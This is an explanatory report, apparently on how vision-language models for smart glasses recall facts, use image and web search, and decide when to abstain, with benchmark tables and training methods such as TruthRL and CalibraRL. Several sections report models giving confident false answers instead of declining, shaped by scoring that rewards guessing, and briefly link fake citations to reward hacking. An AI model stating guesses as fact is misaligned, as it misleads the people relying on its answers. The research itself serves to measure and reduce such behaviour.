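If the model fails because it identifies the entity too late in its layers, a simple remedy is to have it write the name before it answers. The early layers can then process the name like any other text. Many current models already do this because they reason in writing by default.

*Too Late to Recall* tests this with a prompt that has the model briefly describe the picture, name the subject and give some background on it, and then answer the question. Thirteen of the 14 models answered more accurately from pictures with this prompt. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

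| Model | Picture, direct answer | Picture, reasoning first | Name, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Pixtral Large | 56 | 71 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 57 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28 | 43 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 28 | 37 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 19 | 18 | 35 |

GPT-4o closed its gap completely. The smallest LLaVA model lost a point, which the researchers attributed to less orderly replies. The models had to give their direct answers in one to five words with no other text, so the direct-answer scores probably understate how well they would do if they could answer freely.

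Late identity can't explain all of the improvement, because Gemma 3 27B had no gap to close and still gained 11 points. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps text models even on questions that need only one fact. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Most of the remaining benefit came from recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to reach.

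Reasoning helps much less with facts that a model never stored. In text-only tests by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the leading models had stored but failed to recall directly, and only about 5–15% of those they had not stored. A wearer who asks about a supermarket's own-brand biscuits will probably gain little from a model that reasons for longer.

### When the first name is wrong

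*Too Late to Recall* leaves out every picture that a model misidentified, so the gains it reports apply only when the first step, identification, has succeeded. If the model misidentifies the subject, better recall only produces facts about the wrong thing.

A made-up example shows how wrong names could cancel the benefit. Suppose a model names 60% of subjects correctly, and writing the name raises accuracy on those by six points, as it did for GPT-4o. Overall accuracy would then rise by 3.6 points. On the other 40%, the model would sometimes have answered correctly from the general look of the scene, and committing to a wrong name may spoil some of those answers. If that lowered accuracy on those pictures by nine points, the overall loss would also be 3.6 points, cancelling the gain. No study seems to have measured this loss directly.

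Models can recover from a wrong name, though with difficulty. When Min and colleagues inserted their distinctive clues just before the first wrong name, correct identifications rose by 13.3 points. When they inserted the clues just after it, the gain was 7.2 points. A general description of the picture placed after the wrong name gave no benefit.

False claims in a model's reasoning may also contribute to wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in the models' reasoning, and found that answers were substantially more likely to be false when the reasoning contained a false claim. Choosing attempts whose stated facts were all true improved accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the two kinds of error occur together than that one causes the other, since a question about an obscure subject could easily produce both.

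A model reasoning about a picture can also invent visual details. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a model reached the right answer, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. One of the three causes it identifies is that the model misread, invented or read too much into something in the picture.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion for objects that aren't in the picture. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) asked questions that assumed an object was present, such as where the clock was in a picture that might not contain one. Telling four models to think step by step lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The drops were small, the models are now old, and the questions concerned everyday objects, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a named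 building.

Reasoning didn't reliably fix the conflict between memory and supplied text either. Paraselli and colleagues found that with reasoning, the difference between names and pictures stayed about the same in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Ministral 3 8B. It shrank by 11 points in Gemma 3 12B, almost entirely because the model began to ignore the supplied sentence more often when given the name.

A more promising approach is to improve the first step, naming the subject of the picture. Min and colleagues trained two small Qwen3.5 models to look for distinctive clues, using only questions that asked for a name. The models also improved on factual questions about pictures, from 43.7% to 45.7% for the smaller one and from 50.3% to 51.9% for the larger. Rewarding correct names without emphasizing clues gave 45.1% and 51.0%, so most of the smaller model's gain came from ordinary practice at naming. The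 larger model also became more consistent, naming the subject correctly in all eight attempts for 794 of 2,264 pictures, up from 693.

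## Does looking things up reduce false answers?

In the CRAG-MM tests, search made eight of nine models more reliable when they answered. It also made most of them answer more often, and the hallucination rate rose for five of the nine.

### How a visual search works

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a shelf of Campbell's soup cans. The wearer wants to know which country the famous artist who painted this item came from. A full retrieval system could handle the question like this:

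1. A detector, which is a program that locates things in pictures, draws a box around the cans.
2. The system crops the photograph to that box.
3. An image search compares the crop with a large collection of pictures and returns the closest matches, along with any text attached to them.
4. The model compares the matches with the photograph and settles on a name, Campbell's soup.
5. The model rewrites the question so that it makes sense without the picture, for example "Who made the famous paintings of Campbell's soup cans?"
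6. A web search returns pages about *Campbell's Soup Cans*, a set of 32 canvases by Andy Warhol, and another search finds pages about Warhol's life.
7. A ranking program splits the pages into passages and keeps the most relevant ones.
8. The model reads those passages and answers that the artist was American.

If the image search matches the cans to the wrong brand of soup, the rewritten question will contain that brand, and the web search will return pages about it. A ranking program that compares passages only with the rewritten question will favour those that mention the wrong brand. The model may end up with several passages that are consistent with one another but describe the wrong soup.

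A web search sometimes reveals that the system has misidentified a brand of soup in a photograph. If the question is which famous artist painted the soup, and no famous artist painted the brand the system searched for, the search finds nothing useful, and a careful system could go back to the photograph. A search for the price wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the wrong brand has a price too.

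Image search also tends to return something even when the right picture isn't in its collection, since some picture is always the closest. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) proposes a fix for text search, which is to return no passages when the collection can't answer the question. The change is made in the search tool, so it works even with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. But it helps only if the model then abstains or searches again.

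### How often the search tools found the right thing

Wang and colleagues supplied a standard pair of search tools with CRAG-MM and measured each separately. One searches 68,000 pictures of 26,000 entities, and the other searches about 800,000 web pages.

The image collection covers 93.4% of the entities in the questions. Searching it with the whole photograph found the right entity 51.9% of the time, and cropping the photograph by hand raised this to 58.0%. Even with a perfect detector to crop the photograph, the search would miss more than a third of the entities the collection covers.

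One reason is that the tool uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures by general resemblance, so it can easily confuse two similar sofas. Wang and colleagues also deliberately made the search hard by adding up to 30 lookalikes for a question's picture. A commercial service such as Google Lens has many more pictures to match against, so its success rate could be quite different.

Poor photographs make visual search worse. The CRAG-MM tool found fewer entities from first-person photographs than from ordinary ones. *Fix Before Search* (2026) reports that flawed photographs significantly worsened the results of every type of visual search it covered, including commercial services.

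Text search did much better, with the necessary fact appearing in its top 50 results for an estimated 88.6% of questions. This figure may be somewhat high, because Wang and colleagues built the collection partly by running searches that already included the right name.

If the two searches succeeded independently, a system that relied on them for both the name and the fact would find what it needed for

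0.519 × 0.886 ≈ 46%

of the questions, or about 51% with hand-cropped photographs. Real systems can exceed this because the model can name many things without help, and some answers are printed in the picture.

### What search did to the answers

Wang and colleagues also built basic systems around these tools. One version searches with the whole photograph, drops weak matches and gives the model the names and details of the rest. Another also has a small Llama model rewrite the question, then adds extracts from up to 50 web pages. Both versions prompt the model to use the results only if it is confident they apply.

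The table shows the results for single questions, in percentages.

| Model and search | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, none | 28.2 | 39.1 | 32.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, image | 13.5 | 71.0 | 15.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, image and web | 30.1 | 50.1 | 19.8 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 36.6 | 38.0 | 25.4 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, image | 37.9 | 36.8 | 25.3 | 40.0 |
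| Gemini 2.5 Flash, image and web | 49.9 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 37.4 | 43.7 | 19.0 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini, image | 39.3 | 43.9 | 16.8 | 29.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini, image and web | 48.7 | 34.1 | 17.2 | 26.1 |

Image search cut Llama's accuracy by more than half, but it cut wrong answers by about the same proportion. It mainly made Llama abstain more often, on 71% of the questions instead of 39%. When Llama did answer, it was wrong about 54% of the time with or without the image results. The prompt's warnings about irrelevant matches may have caused the extra abstentions.

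Adding web search to image search raised accuracy for all three models, by 9 to 17 points. It also raised the share of questions they answered wrongly, by 4.2 points for Llama, 2.2 for Gemini and 0.4 for GPT-5 Mini (which could be chance). Wrong answers rose because the models answered more questions, even though a larger share of the answers they gave were correct.

With both kinds of search, Gemini was wrong less often when it answered, but it answered more questions and gave more wrong answers overall. Without search, it attempted 62.0% of the questions and got 41.0% of those wrong, or 25.4% of all questions. With search, it attempted 77.4% and got 35.5% of those wrong, or 27.5% of all questions. If it had still attempted only 62.0% with this lower error rate, it would have gotten about 22% of all questions wrong. The questions it newly attempted were probably harder than average, so search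 may have helped more on the original ones than this calculation suggests.

Wang and colleagues tested six other models the same way. In all nine, web search produced more wrong answers than image search alone. Compared with no search, the two searches together lowered the hallucination rate for four models and raised it for five.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst outcome. The net effect of search was to replace its abstentions with false answers. With both searches, its abstentions fell from 28.9% to 0.9% and its wrong answers rose from 40.2% to 68.4%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 30.9% to 30.7%.

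Text models show a milder version of the same problem. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of that half were too vague, such as one about the capital of Georgia that didn't specify the country or the US state. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the others fell from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, and the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

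The models also abstained more often when the retrieved text indicated that the question had no answer. A search about a misidentified product is unlikely to provide such a warning, because it returns ordinary pages about a real product.

### Simple search on photographs from smart glasses

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported worse results for simple search on SUPERGLASSES. They tested 20 models without search and six combinations of a model and a simple search system. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two models they tested both ways.

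| Search | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 32.8 |
| Image search | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| Text search | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| Both | 14.8 | 17.2 |

The simple systems skipped most of the steps in the soup example. They sent the wearer's question to Google as written, so a search about "this item" contained no clue to what the item was. They sent the uncropped photograph to Google Lens and gave the model the resulting text without ranking or filtering it. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant text can harm a model's answers, but a competent search system would do better.

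*CrossModalQA* (2026), a test that requires evidence from several articles and pictures, had a similar result with more elaborate systems. Every system that searched both text and pictures scored below GPT-4o answering without searching, because failed searches left out facts the model needed and added misleading ones.

Jiang and colleagues report only accuracy, so an abstention counts the same as a false answer. Some of the drop from 32.8% to under 20% may have occurred because the model declined to answer after receiving irrelevant pages, as Llama 3.2 90B apparently did in CRAG-MM. The results don't show whether simple search made the models give more false answers.

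### How SuperLens decides when to search

Jiang and colleagues also built SuperLens, a system that searches only when the model seems to need it. The model first assigns the question to a subject area, such as food or plants, and receives instructions written for that area. It then reasons step by step, names the object the question is about and tries to answer. If it identifies missing information, it stops to search for it.

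For the search, the model lists the objects to look up and the questions to ask. A detector finds each object in the photograph and crops it for the image search. Another step splits questions with several hops into simpler ones, such as who painted the soup cans and where that person came from. Each search returns up to five web pages. A ranking program then scores every passage against both the photograph and the question:

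score = 0.4 × match with the photograph + 0.6 × match with the question

The model receives up to ten passages that score at least 0.6. The score takes the photograph into account, so the system has some chance of rejecting a passage about the wrong thing.

The best version of SuperLens, built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, answered 44.1% of the questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues removed or changed individual parts to see how much each contributed.

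| Version | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SuperLens | 44.1 |
| Without image search | 43.8 |
| Without the object detector | 43.4 |
| Without text search | 42.6 |
| Without splitting questions | 40.9 |
| Searching on every question | 32.0 |
| Searching on every question, without the detector or splitting | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B without search | 32.8 |

Deciding when to search mattered far more than any single search tool. When the system had to search on every question, it did slightly worse than the plain model, even with the detector and question splitting. Removing image search lowered the score by only 0.3 points, or about seven questions. This is surprising for a system designed to identify things in photographs, and suggests the model either recognized most things on its own or got little help from the image matches.

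Search may not account for all of the 11-point gain over the plain model. The plain model had to answer in one or two sentences without reasoning first, while SuperLens reasons step by step, which can improve answers even without search. Testing a version of SuperLens that reasoned but never searched would separate the two effects, but the 32.8% in the table is the plain model's score, not the score of such a version.

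The same problem affects the comparison with GPT-4o, which SuperLens beat by 2.19 points. GPT-4o could not search and was given the same instruction to answer briefly. The difference is 53 questions out of 2,422, which could be chance.

SuperLens's overall lead over GPT-4o came from questions that annotators had marked as answerable without a search. SuperLens got 60 more of those 1,020 questions right than GPT-4o did, but seven fewer of the 1,402 that needed a search.

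Search probably helped Qwen, the smaller model inside SuperLens. On questions that needed only a text search, accuracy rose from 24.2% for Qwen alone to 40.3% for SuperLens, slightly above GPT-4o's 38.4%. On questions that needed both kinds of search, it rose from 20.4% to 29.2%, still below GPT-4o's 34.4%. Most of SuperLens's remaining errors came from splitting questions badly or choosing the wrong tool.

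### Models trained to choose their own searches

SuperLens follows a plan its designers wrote, but several other teams have trained models to choose each step themselves. In *SenseNova-MARS*, Chng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a model tools for cropping, image search and text search. The model can take up to ten turns before it answers. During training, it earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for following the required format, and it learns which sequences of steps tend to succeed.

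The table shows average accuracy on seven tests that mostly require outside knowledge.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | With tools and this training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 29.2 | 51.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 35.2 | 53.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 67.6 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9 | 69.1 | – |

All four models gained at least 13 points from the tools alone. Training added another 13 to 16 points for the two Qwen models and brought the larger one level with Gemini 3 Pro.

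Tools don't help every model on every test. The older Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved on average with them, but its accuracy fell from 47.9% to 42.4% on SimpleVQA and from 32.0% to 28.8% on InfoSeek, another set of factual questions about pictures. A weak model may search when it already has the answer, or replace a correct guess with something irrelevant it found.

One of the seven tests comes fairly close to what smart glasses require, although its pictures were not taken with them. Chng and colleagues wrote questions about 305 very detailed photographs of events in 2025. Each question concerns something small or inconspicuous, such as text that covers less than 5% of the picture. The 32B model answered 19.0% of the questions correctly without tools, 34.4% with them and 54.4% after training. The trained 8B model cropped more often on this test than on one with larger subjects.

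*SimpleSearch-VL* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check for wrong matches. Its image search returns a small copy of each matching picture along with the page's title and address, and the model learns to compare that copy with the object in the photograph before relying on the page. Taking the small copies away from the trained model lowered average accuracy on four tests from 69.8% to 66.1%. Accuracy fell on all four, though three of them used samples of only 100 questions.

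The design of the tools can matter as much as training. On the MMSearch test, Qwen3-VL 8B without further training scored 47.4% with the tools from SenseNova-MARS and 62.0% with those from SimpleSearch-VL. Dai and colleagues let the model search first and then choose which pages to read, instead of automatically reading and summarising the top results. Training raised the score to 77.1%.

*ModalSearcher* (2026), from November, trains a similar system on the live web. The system can search with a cropped part of a picture or find pictures that match a text description. If it suspected a plant was a particular species, it could use the text description search to find pictures of that species and compare them with the photograph.

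Long searches are a problem for smart glasses because the wearer is waiting for an answer. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning*, reduced the delay in models with only 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. At each turn, the model chooses from six ready-made statements about what to do next instead of writing out its reasoning. This cut computing time per question by 28–54%, excluding the searches. The larger model averaged 61.4% on seven tests, about the same as the best earlier system of its size. Three of the six statements lead to a search or a crop and three lead to an answer, but none lets the model abstain.

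### Whether the trained models give fewer false answers

Chng, Dai, Zhu and their colleagues all report accuracy without counting abstentions, so their results don't directly show whether false answers became less common. The trained Qwen3-VL 32B got 69.7% of the questions right, so it answered at most 30.3% falsely. Without tools, it answered falsely or abstained on 64.8%. False answers could have increased only if the model had abstained on more than about 34% of the questions without tools.

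Training probably reduces false answers on these tests, mainly by replacing them with correct ones. The correct answers seem unlikely to have mostly replaced abstentions, since the largest Qwen3-VL never abstained on WorldVQA. It is possible, though, because Qwen2.5-VL 72B abstained on 45.9% of the CRAG-MM questions when its prompt told it to admit uncertainty.

SenseNova-MARS and SimpleSearch-VL both give a false answer the same reward as "I don't know", so when a search fails, the model has no reason to abstain and is better off making any guess that might be right. A wearer who asks about an obscure product would then get a guess instead of being told that the search found nothing.

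Changing the training reward can reduce these guesses, at least in text-only systems. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia for answers to multi-hop questions. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model got 55.2% right, abstained on 1.2% and gave false answers to the other 43.6%. When they also rewarded abstention, especially on questions the model had usually got wrong before, false answers fell to 27.9%, abstentions rose to 19.2% and correct answers fell to 52.9%.

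## Why do models guess, and can they be taught to decline?

Chng, Dai and their colleagues trained their search systems with a reward that was no higher for "I don't know" than for a false answer. Most tests of language models use the same scoring, which encourages guessing because a guess might be right, and a wrong one scores no lower than "I don't know".

### What a guess is worth

Suppose a wearer looks at a castle and asks when it was built, and the model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

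CRAG-MM's truthfulness score takes away 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering is worth 2p − 1 points on average and pays only when p is above 50%. A test designer can also start from the confidence level they want, t, and work out the penalty c that produces it:

c = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 90%, for example, requires a penalty of 9 points. The table shows the average value of answering at three levels of p.

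| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Confidence falls below these thresholds quickly on questions with several steps. If a model has 70% confidence in its identification of a castle and 70% confidence in that castle's date, its confidence in the final answer is only 49%, so it should abstain even if a wrong answer loses just 1 point.

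### The argument that tests teach models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training on ordinary text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and that test scoring then discourages developers from removing them.

The argument about text starts from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge collection of documents. Imagine a true-or-false test made up of equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. Any language model can take it, because the researchers can count a statement as "true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, approximately,

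share of errors in the text a model writes ≥ 2 × share of mistakes on the true-or-false test

The exact version subtracts two corrections. One is small when possible false statements far outnumber true ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match its training text well.

A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing about the name indicates which is right. A model that has not learned a particular birthday can't pass the true-or-false test on it, so it will also write wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document was accurate. Models rarely make such mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times in the training text. The date of a village church is more like a birthday, because it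 rarely appears there.

This result applies only to pretrained models. Developers then train them further and could teach them to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its marking guide an abstention may still score lower than a fairly good answer that contains a false statement.

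Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without pictures. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, but it got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors.

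One simple safeguard is to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judges that its two answers disagree. In a test on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced wrong answers for all four models. It also reduced right answers, so each model would rank lower on accuracy with the safeguard than without it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, for example by telling the model that a wrong answer loses 3 points. They want established tests to adopt this, because few developers look at separate hallucination tests. A model could then abstain when guessing would do harm and guess otherwise.

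### Objections to the argument

The scoring incentive is real, but it is harder to say how many false answers it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but does not separate their effects experimentally. A model that misidentifies a moth may simply be unable to tell two species apart.

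The incentive to guess is also weaker for the open questions that wearers ask. A random guess earns an average of a quarter of a point on a four-option multiple-choice question, but almost nothing on a question such as who designed a church. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that guessing on open questions improves the score only if the model has some useful information. It adds that changing how a test is scored affects training directly only when developers use that test as training data.

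A more serious problem is that the threshold rule works only if the model estimates p well. Gemini 3 Pro was so overconfident on WorldVQA that, by its own estimates, it should have answered most questions even with a penalty of 9 points.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. This is true in principle, since a model that always abstains never states anything false. The practical question is how many right answers a model has to give up to avoid the wrong ones.

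### Telling models that errors have consequences

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) measured this trade-off with pictures. They collected 2,079 questions, 553 of them based on exams in subjects such as physics and medicine, and the rest about pages from long documents. They made about 45% of the questions unanswerable. For some, they covered or blurred the picture, hid pages or changed numbers. For others, they rewrote the question to ask about something the picture didn't show. Three human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed that 98% of the questions labelled unanswerable really were.

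The study has two main measures. Answerable accuracy is the share of answerable questions that a model gets right, so an abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. Unanswerable accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstains would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

The ordinary instructions allowed the models to abstain but did not urge them to. The stronger instructions described consequences for wrong answers. The table gives the results in percentages.

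| Model and questions | Answerable accuracy, ordinary | Answerable accuracy, stronger | Unanswerable accuracy, ordinary | Unanswerable accuracy, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, exams | 68.3 | 61.8 | 4.9 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exams | 60.7 | 59.7 | 1.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, exams | 50.0 | 47.3 | 4.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5, documents | 62.9 | 61.2 | 2.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 67.3 | 64.6 | 17.0 | 71.2 |
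| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, documents | 58.2 | 59.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5 answered about 95% of the unanswerable exam questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly 99%. The stronger instructions raised abstention on these questions by more than 30 percentage points for both models, so the models must have had some information about which questions were unanswerable that they had not been using. This supports the view that incentives are part of the problem. They are not the whole problem, because both models still answered most of these questions under the stronger instructions.

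The drop in accuracy on answerable questions was small in most cases. It was largest for GPT-5 on the exam questions, at 6.5 points. GPT-5 gave about 20 fewer right answers there, but it abstained on about 82 more of the unanswerable questions.

That is a good trade on a test where almost half the questions have no answer, but it might be a bad one on smart glasses. If only one question in 20 were unanswerable, the published shares imply that, with the stronger instructions, GPT-5 would give about six fewer right answers per 100 questions and only four or five fewer false ones.

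Abstention rates varied widely with the type of damage. With the stronger instructions and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 78.5% of the exam questions that asked about something absent from the picture or impossible to tell from it. It abstained on 43.3% when the picture was heavily blurred, darkened or blocked by bars, and on 26.2% when the researchers had cropped or masked parts of it. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when it is obvious that information is missing, but try to work around the problem when some evidence remains. Photographs from smart glasses often leave some evidence, such as half a brand name beside a thumb.

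Other ways of encouraging abstention caused larger drops in accuracy on some answerable questions. When told to list what evidence was present and missing before deciding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 62.8% of unanswerable exam questions, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose slightly to 64.3%. On documents, the same method cut accuracy on answerable questions from 67.3% to 46.4%. Adding another copy of the model to check each answer raised accuracy on unanswerable document questions to as high as 95.2%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell to about 46%. Letting the two copies discuss the answer for up to three rounds brought no clear improvement.

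### How much the newest models guess

The models in that study date from 2025. The best comparison of models' willingness to guess as of late 2026 is AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It uses only text questions, so it doesn't measure visual recognition or the effect of a bad photograph.

Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that differs from the one used elsewhere in this report. It divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

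wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

In other words, it shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The figures below come from two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). To make the rates easier to compare, the last column shows the share of all questions each model would answer wrongly if it got a hypothetical 60% right.

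| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know (%) | Wrong answers if 60% were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59 | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | 1.6 |

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, and Gemini 4's low rates show that a capable model can usually decline questions it can't answer. By the same definition, Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 99% of the WorldVQA questions it couldn't answer, and GPT-5.1 on 78%. Nobody seems to have tested whether Gemini 4 declines as often when the questions are about pictures.

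A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate alone doesn't make it useful. Artificial Analysis's *All evaluations*, an undated page that seems to predate Gemini 4, lists the lowest rate as 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

The most accurate model on that page, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% of the questions right, but its overall score was 43, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra. The overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24% wrongly. That means it guessed on roughly 73% of the questions it couldn't answer. Its broad knowledge made up for the guesses under this scoring. With a penalty of 3 points per error, its score would be 67 − 72 = −5.

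### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can build the penalty into training instead of adding it to the prompt. In September 2025, Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers the same question many times, and training makes replies that score above average more likely and the others less likely.

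Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". If only right answers score, the average is 0.25. The abstention and the wrong answers all score 0, so training discourages them equally. Under TruthRL's scoring, the average is (2 − 5) / 8 = −0.375. The abstention's score of 0 is now above average, so training encourages it. If the model had given five right answers and two wrong ones, the average would be +0.375 and training would discourage the abstention. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling those questions in advance.

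Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, compared TruthRL with their own method, which adjusts the rewards in two ways. It penalises a wrong answer more when the model was confident, using

reward = ±1 − 0.5 × (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns about −1.41, and one given with 30% confidence earns about −1.05. CalibraRL takes the confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer.

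The method also varies the reward for abstaining. It uses the number of right and wrong answers in the group to estimate the probability that the model would get the question right less than half the time. With one right answer and three wrong ones, that probability is about 81%, and abstaining earns about +0.31. With three right and one wrong, abstaining earns about −0.31.

The researchers trained two small models on three sets of text questions and gave them five Wikipedia passages with each question. The table shows the averages in percentages, calculated from the published scores. (The paper uses "truthfulness" for the share of replies that are right or abstain, so the last column here corresponds to what it calls "effective reliability".)

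| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 32.9 | 36.5 | 30.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, only right answers rewarded | 53.8 | 0.1 | 46.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42.2 | 37.5 | 20.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36.0 | 49.8 | 14.2 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 39.4 | 25.4 | 35.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, only right answers rewarded | 55.3 | 0.0 | 44.7 | 10.5 |
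| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 38.3 | 38.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL | 40.0 | 40.8 | 19.2 | 20.9 |

Rewarding only right answers almost eliminated abstention in both models. The comparison changed the reward but kept the questions and passages the same, so it is fairly direct evidence that rewarding guessing causes false answers, at least in small models.

Compared with that training, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 46.1% to 20.3%, but it also cut correct answers from 53.8% to 42.2%. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct one does good.

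CalibraRL's advantage over TruthRL is less clear. On Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On Llama, it gave about six fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about six fewer right ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm an error does. The comparison also relies on runs of TruthRL by CalibraRL's developers, and each result seems to come from a single training run.

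Training a model to abstain on one type of question may not teach it when to abstain on others. Llama scored −1.4 for truthfulness on multi-hop questions when Zhang and colleagues trained it on trivia questions, compared with 5.1 when they trained it on multi-hop questions. People wearing smart glasses ask about many subjects, from buildings to biscuits, so a system for them would probably need varied training.

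### Teaching a model to notice missing evidence

TruthRL and CalibraRL reward the final answer. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to decide whether the retrieved passages contained enough evidence. Their examples either included the necessary passage or replaced it with a similar but unhelpful one.

The model earns a reward of 0.5 points for using the required format and another point for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If the evidence is sufficient, the model can earn more by quoting the right sentence and giving the right answer. If it misjudges the evidence, it gets nothing beyond the first 0.5 points, even if its answer is right. When the evidence is missing, the model can still offer a tentative answer as long as it includes a warning, which GRACE counts as an abstention.

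The table shows the percentage of questions each model handled correctly on QASPER, which asks about scientific papers, and HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions.

| Model | QASPER, enough evidence | QASPER, evidence missing | HotpotQA, enough evidence | HotpotQA, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, after | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |
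| Llama 8B, before | 70.6 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama 8B, after | 70.1 | 74.5 | 88.9 | 44.6 |

On QASPER, both models became much better at detecting missing evidence, and their scores on the other questions fell by at most 4.5 points. On HotpotQA, Llama abstained far too often before training. Training fixed that, but it also halved the share of questions on which the model correctly reported missing evidence.

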